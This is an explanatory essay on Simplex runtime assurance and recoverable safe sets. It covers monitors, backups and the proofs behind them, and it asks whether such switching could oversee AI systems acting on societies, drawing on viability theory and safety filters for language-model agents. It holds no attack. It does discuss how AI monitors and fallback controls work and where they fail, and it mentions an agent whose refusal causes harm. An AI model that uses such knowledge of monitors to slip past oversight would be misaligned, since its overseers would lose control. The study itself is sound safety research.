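# Whether social systems have the recoverable safe set that Simplex switching needs

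## How Simplex switching works and what its safety proof requires

The Simplex architecture is a design for running a machine with control software that nobody has proved safe. This software, called the advanced controller, is capable and normally runs the machine. A backup controller is simpler, and its designers have proved that it can keep the machine safe if it takes over while the machine is within a certain range of states. A monitor checks the machine's state at short intervals and switches control to the backup before the machine leaves that range. Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, a family of methods that check a system while it runs and override unsafe actions.

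Some plans for verified AI would apply the Simplex design to AI systems that act on people, markets and institutions. A society would then need something like the range of states from which a backup can still rescue a machine. Whether a society has such a range depends a good deal on what the proof assumes about machines, which engineers have written down.

Simplex was originally meant to let industrial control systems take new software modules while running, even if those modules contained errors (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*). *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the idea to a vapor-deposition process used in making semiconductors. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gave it a more general form, which Crenshaw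 (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, describes as a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sorting a list is about the simplest case of Simplex switching. A fast, unproven program sorts the list, and a short check confirms that the items are in order and none is missing. If the check fails, a slow but proven program sorts the original list instead. This always works because the original list is still there. A machine in motion has no saved starting state to return to, and most of the theory below deals with that difference.

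### The F-16 that pulled itself up

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

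Here the advanced controller is a human pilot, but the design is the same. The backup is a single fixed maneuver, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. The monitor calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the maneuver began now and compares it with a digital terrain map. If that path comes within a buffer of the ground, the system starts the maneuver. The pilot can therefore dive toward a mountain without triggering the system, as long as the maneuver would still clear the terrain by more than the buffer.

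The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated summary, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 and states that it can prevent 98 percent of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground.

Pilots first had to accept Auto GCAS, and one said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers ranked their aims as do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions, in that order. The system therefore does not intervene during landing or aerial refueling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. To set the timing, a 1995 study had pilots fly at the ground and start a recovery when they could no longer stand to wait. From the results, the designers decided that a takeover with less than 1.5 seconds to spare does not count as a nuisance.

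### Safe now and safe for good

Let x stand for the state of a system, meaning every quantity that matters to its future, such as position, speed and fuel. The designers write each safety rule as a function φ of the state that must not fall below zero. The constraint set C contains all states that break no rule at this moment:

C = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every rule i}

For two aircraft in formation, Hobbs and colleagues use a single rule, that they stay at least 30 meters apart. A wingman at 31 meters obeys the rule, but if it is closing too fast to turn away, it will break the rule whatever the pilot or computer does. A state can therefore satisfy the rule and still lead unavoidably to a violation, because controls have limited power and motion does not stop at once. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*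 that, for the same reason, the monitor cannot simply check whether the next state is safe. By the time that check fails, it may be too late to prevent the violation.

The stronger notion is forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a given controller if a system that starts inside the set never leaves it. The recoverable set R contains the states from which the backup controller keeps the system inside C for good. Write b(t; x) for the state that the system reaches after the backup has run for a time t from x. Then

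R = {x : b(t; x) is in C for all t ≥ 0}

The time in this definition has no upper limit. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, explains that this is because nobody can, in general, bound how long the backup needs to overcome the system's momentum toward unsafe states. Momentum here is meant "in a general sense, not limited to physical motion".

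The viability kernel is the set of all states from which at least one permitted course of action keeps the system inside C forever, whether or not anyone has programmed that course of action. Unlike R, it does not depend on which backup the designers chose. R lies inside the viability kernel, which lies inside C.

The literature uses "safe set" in different senses. Hobbs and colleagues use it for a forward invariant set. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), on learned controllers for mobile-phone networks, uses it for the constraint set, and calls confusing the constraint set with the recoverable set "a common error" in applied work. A monitor that waits until the system reaches the edge of the constraint set switches too late, because the system can leave the recoverable set before it gets there.

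### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle is d meters from a wall and moving toward it at v meters per second, with brakes that can slow it by at most 1 m/s². The only constraint is that it must not hit the wall, so the constraint set includes every state with d > 0, at any speed.

Full braking from speed v takes v²/2 meters, so the backup can stop the vehicle before it hits the wall exactly when v² ≤ 2d, where d is the distance to the wall. At 50 meters, the highest safe speed is 10 m/s. A vehicle doing 12 m/s there has broken no rule, but it needs 72 meters to stop and will hit the wall at about 6.6 m/s even with full braking.

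Hobbs and colleagues define a margin for this case, which in the present notation is h = 2d − v². This margin shows why the recoverable set is forward invariant. Under full braking, the distance d shrinks at the rate v, so 2d falls at the rate 2v. The speed falls by 1 m/s each second, so v² also falls at the rate 2v, and h stays constant. A vehicle that begins to brake with h at or above zero therefore keeps that margin until it stops.

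Full braking stops the vehicle in the shortest distance, so the recoverable set and the viability kernel coincide when the backup brakes fully. If the designers choose a gentler backup, such as braking at 0.5 m/s² for passenger comfort, the recoverable set becomes smaller than the viability kernel. The highest recoverable speed at 50 meters is then about 7.1 m/s. Between 7.1 and 10 m/s, full braking would still stop the vehicle in time, but the gentler backup would not.

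Delay shrinks the recoverable set in much the same way. If the vehicle holds its speed for T seconds before the brakes take effect, it needs vT + v²/2 meters to stop, and the highest safe speed falls to −T + √(T² + 2d). This assumes that the advanced controller doesn't accelerate during the delay. A faulty one might, so the monitor has to allow for that acceleration to guarantee safety.

| Delay before full braking | Highest safe speed at 50 m, vehicle holds its speed during the delay | Highest safe speed at 50 m, vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s² during the delay |
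|---|---|---|
| none | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 1 second | 9.05 m/s | 8.10 m/s |
| 5 seconds | 6.18 m/s | 2.25 m/s |

The brakes, wall and rule are the same in every row. If the delay is five seconds and the advanced controller is hostile or broken, the vehicle has to move very slowly.

### The proof

Yang and colleagues give the standard argument. At each check, the monitor works out every state the machine could reach before the next check under the advanced controller's current command. The advanced controller may continue only if none of those states breaks a rule and every state possible at the next check is recoverable. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

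Safety follows by induction. The machine starts in a recoverable state. Suppose it is recoverable at some check. If the advanced controller passes the check, the machine stays within the rules until the next check and is still recoverable then. If the advanced controller fails, the backup takes over from a state that is recoverable by assumption and keeps the machine safe from then on.

The safety proof depends only on the starting state, the recoverable set, and the prediction from one check to the next, so it holds whatever the quality of the advanced controller. That controller can be a badly trained neural network, and designers can replace it without repeating the proof, which makes Simplex appealing for AI. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that runtime assurance should supplement, not replace, confidence in the advanced controller.

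In practice the monitor often compares the margin h with a threshold. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020) set the threshold at the largest amount by which h could fall in one time step, and switch to the backup when h is below it. For the vehicle at 9 m/s, with ten checks a second, the worst command is full acceleration, which reduces the margin by about 3.6 per step. At 50 meters and 9 m/s the margin is 19, so the advanced controller keeps control. At the same distance, the backup takes over at about 9.8 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues give the formula, but the inequality in their equation 23 is reversed, so as printed the backup would act when the margin is large. They correctly explain beside it that the backup acts near the boundary.

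### Mapping the set in advance or looking ahead

One way to find the recoverable set is to compute it beforehand and store it as a formula, so that the monitor only has to evaluate h, which takes little computation. Hobbs and colleagues call such sets explicit. The usual tools are functions that behave like the margin above, with a proof that they can never cross zero under the backup. But the method scales badly. Yang and colleagues note that the effort of exploring states tends to grow exponentially with the number of quantities in the model. The largest system they cite for computing reachable states during operation has 30 quantities. The computed set also tends to be smaller than the real one, so the monitor interrupts when it doesn't need to.

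The other way is to look ahead. The monitor simulates the backup from the present state and checks whether that one path stays within the rules, without mapping the whole set. Auto GCAS works this way. A simulation has to end, but R is defined over unlimited time, so the simulated path must finish in a small set of states already known to be safe indefinitely. For a car, that can be standing still in a safe place. Designers of fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, use a circle the aircraft can fly until someone decides what to do. For spacecraft, they use orbits that never come too close to anything. Look-ahead works better for complicated systems and changing surroundings, but small errors in the model matter more as the simulated path gets longer.

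Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues extend the look-ahead idea in a black-box version that needs no proven backup program. An unproven program proposes a complete plan for getting to safety, and the monitor simulates the plan and stores it if it passes. When a later proposal fails or arrives late, the machine follows the last plan that passed. They tested this on groups of simulated F-16s steered by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands, and the aircraft did not collide. The method still assumes an accurate model of the system. Mehmood and colleagues do not find that burdensome because ordinary control theory assumes one too, which seems fair for aircraft.

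In late 2026, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*. They built a delivery robot that must stay within 1 meter of its path. Before deployment, they computed a separate recoverable set for each range of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes of computing for each version of the backup. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates which curvatures lie ahead and keeps only the states that are recoverable under all of them. This set is larger than one that must hold for every curvature the robot might meet. They also gave the robot two backups, one that can recover from more states and one that recovers faster, with rules for switching from one to the other.

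In their tests, the look-ahead that was enough under the proof's equations was too short for the physical robot. In simulations using those equations, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within 1 meter in all 4,000 runs with injected faults. With the same setting, the robot strayed as far as 3.3 meters in a more realistic simulation with slipping wheels, and more than 11 meters in tests on the physical machine. Looking ten steps ahead kept it within bounds in the realistic simulation but not always on the physical machine, and only fifteen steps kept it within bounds in every configuration. The team found that number by trial and error, so the guarantee for the physical robot rests partly on testing. They say that building slip and motor delay into the model could replace the trial and error.

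*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) changes what designers must certify to a tube of states around a reference recovery path. The monitor tracks a measure of distance from that path. The advanced controller need not follow the path or even tend toward it, but it must stay inside the tube, where recovery is still possible. This gives robots working near their physical limits more room to perform, but it makes the method depend even more on knowing what recovery looks like.

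### Handing control back

After a rescue, a person or an automatic rule must decide when the advanced controller may return. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the alarm condition clears. Near the boundary, this can make the system switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out motors and jolts passengers. A latched system keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition holds. Auto GCAS stays latched until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, and other designs stay latched until a human operator inspects the problem and resets the system.

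Requiring a wider safety margin to return to the advanced controller than to leave it also prevents flipping between controllers. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues return control only when the margin is several times the switching threshold. If it must be m times the threshold, the advanced controller is guaranteed at least m steps before the next switch.

### The five requirements

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that use a learned model of their surroundings, notes that runtime assurance needs a backup and a switching condition, and that an alarm alone does not qualify. According to the survey, anyone who applies the design to a new kind of controller must separately establish trustworthy observations, the authority to intervene, and a fast enough response. In total, the proof above has five requirements.

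1. **An agreed constraint set.** The proof starts from C and cannot say whether C is right. Hobbs and colleagues separate verification, which asks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which asks whether it meets the needs of its users. The induction is pure verification. Jäger and colleagues took their 1-meter limit from the case of a robot on a sidewalk, and they say that other limits would do as well. F-16 pilots can choose between two sizes of safety buffer, so even there the line is partly a matter of how much risk the person in the cockpit will take.

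2. **Known dynamics under the backup.** The designers need not predict everything the advanced controller might do over the long run, but they must know how the system behaves once the backup has it. Suppose the road to the wall is icy and the brakes deliver a quarter of what the model assumes. A vehicle that the monitor passes as safe at 50 meters and 10 m/s then hits the wall at about 8.7 m/s, with the backup working perfectly. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, make the general point that physical failures can change the dynamics so that the original design no longer works. Uncertainty as such is not fatal. If the designers can put bounds on it, they can compute a smaller set that holds for every case within the bounds.

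3. **A backup with enough power over the system.** Take a disturbance that grows by 10 percent each step if nobody corrects it, with a limit of 100. To hold it at the limit, the backup must be able to push back by 10 per step. With a push of only 6, it can bring the disturbance down from anything under 60, and states between 60 and 100 break no rule but are lost. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* demands a backup with more authority than the advanced controller, on the ground that it could not otherwise undo what the advanced controller did. That is stricter than Simplex needs in general. The vehicle's backup uses the same brakes as the advanced controller, and early switching makes up for it. *RESCUE* (2026), a test of alarms for robots steered by AI models, shows how much the choice of intervention matters. In 66 failed runs, letting the robot simply carry on from some earlier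 moment met the test for recovery in 14. A scripted recovery routine raised that to 33. In 32 runs neither worked from any saved moment.

4. **Timely observation of the state.** Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, split this into two problems for a computer to check: whether the monitor samples often enough, and whether the system gets back to low risk within a fixed time. The readings must also be true, since a monitor with false inputs can pass a doomed state. In the *RESCUE* tests the alarms often came after the last moment at which recovery was possible. For the runs that could recover by carrying on, that moment typically fell at step 44 of 220. When the robot later dropped an object, the drop typically came 34 steps after it, so a monitor waiting for visible trouble had no chance.

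5. **A backup that neither the advanced controller's past actions nor the switch itself has altered.** In one of the spacecraft examples from Hobbs and colleagues, every maneuver burns fuel, and the backup needs fuel as well. A reckless advanced controller could use it up without breaking a rule about distance. The solution is to count fuel as part of the state, so that the recoverable set shrinks as the tank empties. Yang and colleagues treat the act of switching in the same way: in their model of a water tank, shutting off the pump lets in one more unit of water, and the proof allows for it. Trouble comes from influences that the model leaves out. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore wants the safety case to examine the sensors, power, processors, memory and communication links that the two controllers share. A fault in any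 of these can disable the backup together with the advanced controller, and a proof that treats the two as independent will not reveal it.

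## The case that social systems can have a recoverable set

To prove that a society can be kept safe by Simplex switching, supporters need only a bound on what might happen once the backup takes over, not a prediction of what will happen. The bound can be wide, as long as the backup can cope with everything inside it. In an epidemic, for example, modellers could show that some measure keeps infections under a limit for every pattern of contact they consider possible, without forecasting who will meet whom.

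### Plans for verified AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of methods that aim for a quantitative guarantee about what an AI system will do. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does.

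Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model can represent people as a set of possible behaviours, without predicting which will occur. This is their answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to model, especially where people are involved. They ask for a model that covers every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of covering too much. If the model allows every course of events that can really happen, and some that can't, a proof that holds for all of them also holds for the real one.

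This caution shrinks the recoverable set. In the earlier example of a disturbance that grows by 10 percent each step, a backup that can push back by 6 recovers from anything under 60. If the designers know only that growth lies between 5 and 15 percent, they must plan for 15, and the same backup is then guaranteed to recover only from disturbances under 40. A society's range of possible behaviour is wide, so the recoverable set that designers can guarantee could be very small or empty.

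Dalrymple and colleagues concede that nobody can model social phenomena with full rigour. They also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations. Even a self-driving car can change its surroundings. If other drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively, a failure rate measured over earlier miles may no longer apply.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, turned these ideas into a research programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that models the consequences of another AI system's actions and keeps that system within agreed limits. The plan included a backup policy to switch to and a tool with which experts could build and connect models of power grids, epidemics and research plans, so that a lockdown in the epidemic model would change electricity demand in the grid model. The plan required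 a domain to be predictable in principle. Much of the disagreement about societies is over how many social domains meet this condition.

In May 2026, Ammann's new version of *Safeguarded AI* kept the Simplex design but narrowed its use. The programme now starts with cybersecurity. It plans to use a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller in systems where software interacts with physical or operational processes, such as energy, transport and supply chains. The specifications may limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The programme still includes epidemiology and macroeconomic modelling, but as scientific modelling, where Ammann wants models that experts can inspect and use for important decisions, "not certified autonomy". Ammann suggests that verification there may have to check whether a model is consistent, because showing that it is correct may be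 impossible.

ARIA's current programme therefore does not propose a Simplex switch for an economy or an epidemic. The closest applications it lists are decision aids for vaccine supply chains and hospital triage. These systems also include people, but an organisation runs them and can say what the backup is.

### Viability theory and the regions of a managed system

The mathematics for the larger claim already exists. The viability kernel comes from viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed to study how to keep a system within a set of acceptable states. Researchers have applied the theory to fisheries, forests, water supplies and the competition between languages. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2017) mentions a review with about 80 examples from sustainability studies.

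Viability theory treats all ways of influencing a system alike. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) instead separates the default course, which a system follows if nobody intervenes, from management, which is deliberate intervention of limited strength. The paper starts with a constraint set, called the desirable or "sunny" region, and sorts all states by what management can still achieve from them.

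A shelter is a region in which the system stays inside the constraint set indefinitely without management. The manageable region also includes the states from which the system can stay inside the constraint set only with management. It is the same as the viability kernel, apart from technical details at its edge. In Simplex terms, the shelter is the recoverable set of a backup that does nothing.

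The names of the other regions come from a picture of a boat on a river, where rowing stands for management.

| Region | Inside the constraint set now? | What management can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Yes | Unnecessary |
| Glade | Yes | Reach a shelter without breaking a limit |
| Lake | Yes | Stay inside the limits for good, or reach a shelter by breaking a limit on the way |
| Backwater | Yes | Stay inside the limits for good, but never reach a shelter |
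| Eddy | Yes or no | Return inside the limits again and again, but never stay there |
| Abyss | Yes or no | Spend some more time inside the limits, but end in a trench |
| Trench | No | Nothing: the system never gets back inside the limits |

Shelters, glades, lakes and backwaters together make up the manageable region. The full scheme also includes states outside this region from which a system can still enter it, but only after breaking a limit.

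Lakes are a problem for Simplex switching because the only way from a lake to a shelter leads through states that break a limit. Heitzig and colleagues describe this as a choice between uninterrupted desirability and eventual safety. A Simplex monitor blocks every path that breaks a limit, so it would impose permanent management whatever the people concerned preferred. Kittel and colleagues add that a system can't stay in some lakes indefinitely. If nobody chooses the way to the shelter in time, the best that remains is a backwater.

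### Manageable for good, with no shelter

A society can be manageable forever and have no shelter at all. Heitzig and colleagues show this with a model that two economists, James Brander and Scott Taylor, had built to explain the rise and fall of the population of Easter Island. Let x be the number of people and y the stock of forest:

dx/dt = δx + φγxy

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/κ) − γxy

In the first equation, the population shrinks at a fixed rate (δ is negative) unless the harvest supports it. In the second, the forest regrows at a rate r toward a maximum κ and shrinks by the amount harvested. Management changes γ, the harvest rate.

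In one of their cases, the population must stay above 1,200 and the forest stock above 2,000. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the state where the island settles. At the default harvest rate, that is about 1,094 people and a stock of 4,688, so the population ends up below its limit. At a harvest rate 70 percent higher, it is about 1,590 people and a stock of 2,757, which satisfies both limits. The islanders can stay within the limits as long as they maintain the higher rate. If they return to the default, the population eventually falls below 1,200, whatever state the island starts in.

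Changing the numbers in the same equations changes the result. With a larger forest and a lower default harvest rate, the island settles inside the limits by itself, so it has a shelter. If the limits rise to 4,000 people and a stock of 3,000, no state is manageable. The islanders can then still return inside the limits repeatedly if they can double the harvest rate, but if they can raise it by only 40 percent, they eventually leave the limits for good. This mathematics therefore gives no general answer to whether social systems have a recoverable set, because the answer depends on the system, where the limits lie and how strong the management is.

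If a society has no shelter, Simplex switching can never drop control. The society may still have a recoverable set, but only for a backup that keeps managing it. Officials following a simple rule might serve as that backup, but turning the AI system off and letting things take their course would not be enough. The backup also needs money, staff and authority for as long as the society lasts.

Heitzig and colleagues give solar geoengineering as a possible example of such dependence. If people cooled the planet by reflecting sunlight instead of cutting emissions, and a crisis or technical failure interrupted the cooling, the climate would change very rapidly. Their extreme case of a backwater is a "machine world", in which humanity controls nature in every detail and has changed ecosystems too much ever to stop controlling them.

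Another of their examples, a purely economic one, is more encouraging. A dirty and a clean technology produce the same good, such as electricity, and each gets cheaper the more of it people have produced. Without intervention, the technology with the larger accumulated output drives the other out. The limit is a ceiling on dirty production, and the only management is a subsidy that halves the cost factor of the clean technology. Once the clean technology is far enough ahead, the government can end the subsidy and dirty production stays under the ceiling. The system is then in a shelter, because producing more of the leading technology makes it cheaper still and extends its lead. The same feedback can also favor the dirty technology. If that technology is too far ahead, a subsidy of this size no longer helps, and the system is in an abyss or a trench.

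### A model of climate, output and energy

Kittel and colleagues applied the scheme to a small model of the world economy and the climate. It has three variables: A is the carbon in the atmosphere above the pre-industrial level, in billions of tonnes, Y is yearly world output in dollars, and S is the accumulated knowledge of how to produce renewable energy, measured by past production. With time in years, they change as follows:

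dA/dt = E − A/50

dY/dt = (β − θA)Y

dS/dt = R − S/50

E stands for emissions and R for renewable energy production. The land and oceans take up extra carbon over about 50 years, and knowledge fades over about the same time. Output grows at a basic rate β minus climate damage proportional to A. Energy demand is proportional to output, and fossil fuels supply a share of 1/(1 + (S/σ)²), where σ is the level of knowledge at which fossil and renewable energy cost the same. Producing more renewable energy increases knowledge, which makes renewables cheaper and raises their share.

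The constraint set has two boundaries. Atmospheric carbon must stay less than 345 billion tonnes above the pre-industrial level, which corresponds to 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Output must stay above $40 trillion a year, the world's output in 2000. Kittel and colleagues call the output boundary a rough stand-in for a decent livelihood, since total output doesn't show how people share it. Governments have two policies, which they can combine and switch between at any time. One halves the basic growth rate from 3 to 1.5 percent a year, and the other halves the cost of renewable energy relative to fossil energy.

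The model has a shelter, the set of states with so much renewable knowledge that fossil fuels die out without any policy, while output keeps growing and the extra carbon slowly disappears. A thin glade lies next to it. The model also has a backwater, where even the renewable policy is too weak to displace fossil fuels, but governments can keep carbon under its limit by restraining growth. The table gives the states in which a purely fossil economy settles, with the middle row worked out from the equations.

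| Basic growth rate | Carbon above pre-industrial level | Yearly output | Inside both boundaries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (default) | 350 billion tonnes | $48.4 trillion | No, too much carbon |
| 2.7% | 315 billion tonnes | $43.5 trillion | Yes |
| 1.5% (low-growth policy) | 175 billion tonnes | $24.2 trillion | No, too little output |

Governments can get the effect of the middle row by alternating between the default and the low-growth policy. Kittel and colleagues write that no growth rate satisfies both boundaries, but their equations and later discussion contradict this. In the middle row, climate damage cancels growth, and output is more than a third below the $70 trillion they use for the present. This backwater would be safe by the model's two rules, but few governments would choose it.

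Using data from around 2015, they place the present world in a lake with a deadline. Humanity could push the energy transition, exceed a boundary for a time and reach the shelter, or it could restrain growth and stay inside the boundaries but have to manage forever. But they also report that another team, which analysed the same three-equation model with a machine-learning method, placed the present world in a glade, from which people can reach the shelter without exceeding any boundary.

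Computing the set is part of the difficulty. The standard method, due to Patrick Saint-Pierre, covers the constraint set with a grid of points. For each point, a computer calculates where every available policy would lead after one short step. It deletes the points from which no policy leads to a remaining point, and repeats this until there are no more to delete. The remaining points approximate the viability kernel, and a finer grid with shorter steps makes the approximation closer. But the method approximates the kernel from outside, so the result usually includes some states that are not viable, and a monitor that used it directly could classify one of those states as safe. The recoverable sets that engineers compute usually have the opposite error and leave out some recoverable states.

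The boundary between regions can also depend on small choices. In the default case, the fossil economy settles at 350 billion tonnes of extra carbon, 5 billion over the limit. In *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, an earlier version of the paper, Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) explain that they took 2°C of warming to mean 450 parts per million, converted that to 350 billion tonnes and set the damage so that growth stops there. The carbon limit is also 450 parts per million, but for the limit they used 345 billion tonnes, a difference that looks like rounding. With a limit of 355 billion tonnes, the surroundings of the default fossil equilibrium would be a shelter, and a society there could give up management altogether.

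Kittel and colleagues meant the model to illustrate the method, so none of this counts against the method itself. But it suggests that a claim such as "this economy has no shelter" needs a check of how much the answer changes when the numbers change slightly.

### Safety filters for AI that deals with people

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) apply the safety filter to a single AI system and the person who uses it. The filter, a close relative of Simplex switching, checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to a violation later. They distinguish what people value, which an AI system should pursue, from what people need, which it must never violate. They define safety as meeting a person's critical needs at all times, so unsafe states include physical injury, financial ruin and psychological harm.

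One of their examples is a child who asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. "Take a bowl" is harmless advice at that moment, but the child may take a metal bowl and later microwave it. A filter that looks ahead would change the advice to a microwave-safe bowl while there is still time. So in conversation, as in braking, an action can be safe now but lead to harm later.

Bajcsy and Fisac treat the exchange as a game against the worst user that the designers allow for. Let z be the AI system's internal record of the situation and F the set of records in which it judges that a critical need may have been violated. The safe set is

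Ω = {z : some AI policy keeps z out of F for all time, whatever allowed thing the person does}

This is a viability kernel with an opponent. The filter has the same parts as a Simplex design, with a fallback policy that aims only to avoid harm. The theorem applies the Simplex induction in a new setting to show that the filter keeps the system out of F if the monitor predicts correctly and the person takes only allowed actions. This holds for any fallback policy, but a poor one makes the filter intervene more often.

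The designers choose how much human behaviour to allow for. They can include every action open to a person, which makes the guarantee broad but may leave the system with hardly anything it can safely do. They can instead leave out reckless actions, such as causing harm in full knowledge of the consequences. This gives the system more freedom, but the guarantee no longer holds once someone takes one of those actions.

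Another gap is that F contains only the states that the AI system judges to be failures. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that a chatbot may not notice that it has hurt someone. In that case the theorem still holds, but it does not make the person safer.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built filters of this kind for agents based on large language models and tested them in simulations of driving, online commerce and driver assistance. Most existing safeguards for such agents only block outputs that look unsafe. Pandya and colleagues object that if an agent refuses to steer a fast car toward safety, the refusal causes the crash, so their filter learns what to do instead.

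The filter is trained using a measure of how far the world is from failure, such as how much a user's bank balance exceeds a month's living costs. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, but this training looks for the action whose worst future moment is least bad, because many profitable days don't make up for one bankruptcy. The exact equation for this doesn't suit standard learning algorithms, so the training uses a version that gives less weight to the distant future. The trained filter serves as both monitor and fallback, and the same filter can protect different language models without access to their internal workings.

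In all three settings, the filters detected danger more accurately than safeguards that judge the text of an output, without worsening the agents' task performance. They also steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy, and balanced safety and task performance better than blocking did. This is the best experimental support so far for the idea that a recoverable set can exist where the controller's actions are words and purchases. It is not a Simplex guarantee, because the fallback is a trained model that has not been proved safe, and the training averages over possible outcomes, whereas Bajcsy and Fisac want the worst case. The tests also used simulated worlds far smaller than a market or a public institution.

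### From the model to the society

A recoverable set computed in a model also holds for the real system if the model covers everything the real system might do. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this coverage in a world model, but the climate and economy model falls far short of it because it gives exactly one future for each sequence of policies.

Nobody knows θ, the strength of climate damage, to within 10 percent, and an error of that size can put the economy outside one of its boundaries. Suppose governments hold the basic growth rate at 2.7 percent, which keeps the fossil economy inside both boundaries in the model. If θ is really 10 percent lower than its value in the model, growth continues for longer and carbon settles at 350 billion tonnes, above its limit. If θ is 10 percent higher, output settles at about $39.6 trillion, below its limit.

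Defenders of the view argue that governments can watch the economy and correct it. If they see carbon rising slowly, they can lower the growth rate to 2.6 percent, and if output falls, they can raise it to 2.8 percent. Each change brings the economy back inside both boundaries in the case it is meant for. A controller that responds to what it observes can work with a much rougher model than one that follows a fixed plan. This may be the best reason to think a small model could be useful for a large society.

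But the reply assumes that somebody can set a country's growth rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, and do it soon enough. Heitzig and colleagues assume that management can switch courses instantly. They explain that to represent slow management, they would add the policy itself as a variable. Delay shrinks the recoverable set, as it does for a vehicle with slow brakes, and added variables make the set harder to compute. With 100 grid points for each variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. Kittel and colleagues say that larger models will require better algorithms.

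Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, avoid the computing problem by sampling states instead of mapping the whole recoverable set. They draw starting states at random, simulate each one and measure the share that stay inside the limits for a given time. This works for models with many variables, including power grids. The share is useful for comparing policies, but it doesn't show whether the present state is recoverable, which a monitor has to determine. In one of their examples, a model of the carbon cycle, the land can lose almost all its carbon and later regain it. They count such a path as a failure because civilisation would have collapsed in the meantime and the model "would no longer be valid". A social model may also be least reliable near the limits, where a backup has to work.

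Proponents of this view still have to show that a set computed with a few variables is informative about the society those variables describe. Jäger and colleagues found the gap between their equations and their delivery robot by running the robot. The equivalent for a society would be a record of the backup bringing the real system back from states near the limit, in conditions that the model covers. Electricity grid operators can collect such records in the course of their work. A whole economy seldom comes near its limits, and the conditions differ somewhat each time it does.

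## The case that social systems have no recoverable set

Sceptics reply that a society's circumstances never repeat closely enough for such a record to prove much. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) makes the classic version of this argument. It divides problems into "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or winning at chess, and "wicked" ones, which include almost every question of public policy. Rittel and Webber had freeways, poverty and street crime in mind, not control software, but several of the ten properties they list for wicked problems conflict with what the Simplex proof requires.

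### Wicked problems and the five requirements

The proof starts from an agreed constraint set. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots with runtime assurance, proves its safety theorem for a set of safe states that the programmer supplies. Rittel and Webber deny that anyone could supply such a set for a society. They argue that a plural society has no undisputed public good, so people can call a policy better or worse but not correct or false, and their verdicts depend on their interests and values.

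Two of the properties concern the requirement that designers know how the system behaves under the backup. The first is that every wicked problem is essentially unique. Two cities may match on everything a planner lists, but an unlisted difference may still decide whether a subway that succeeded in one will succeed in the other. The second is that wicked problems have no stopping rule. A chess player knows when the game is over, but the effects of a policy keep spreading, and planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Social policy may therefore have no permanently safe state in which a monitor's look-ahead could end. Planners who can't tell when a problem is solved also can't tell when to hand control back, but that matters less for safety because *SOTER* has a separate condition for returning control, and its safety theorem does not depend on that condition.

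Rittel and Webber say less about whether a backup would have enough power, but they do argue that every wicked problem is a symptom of another. Street crime may come from poverty or a lack of opportunity, and deeper causes are harder to act on. A backup that could only add police patrols might therefore be too weak, however early it took over.

Simplex switching requires timely observation, but "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" claims that a wicked problem has no immediate and no ultimate test of a solution. Consequences arrive in waves over a long period, and later ones may outweigh the early benefits. If a school reform reduces pupils' earnings twenty years later, monthly checks won't reveal the harm in time unless someone knows what early sign to measure.

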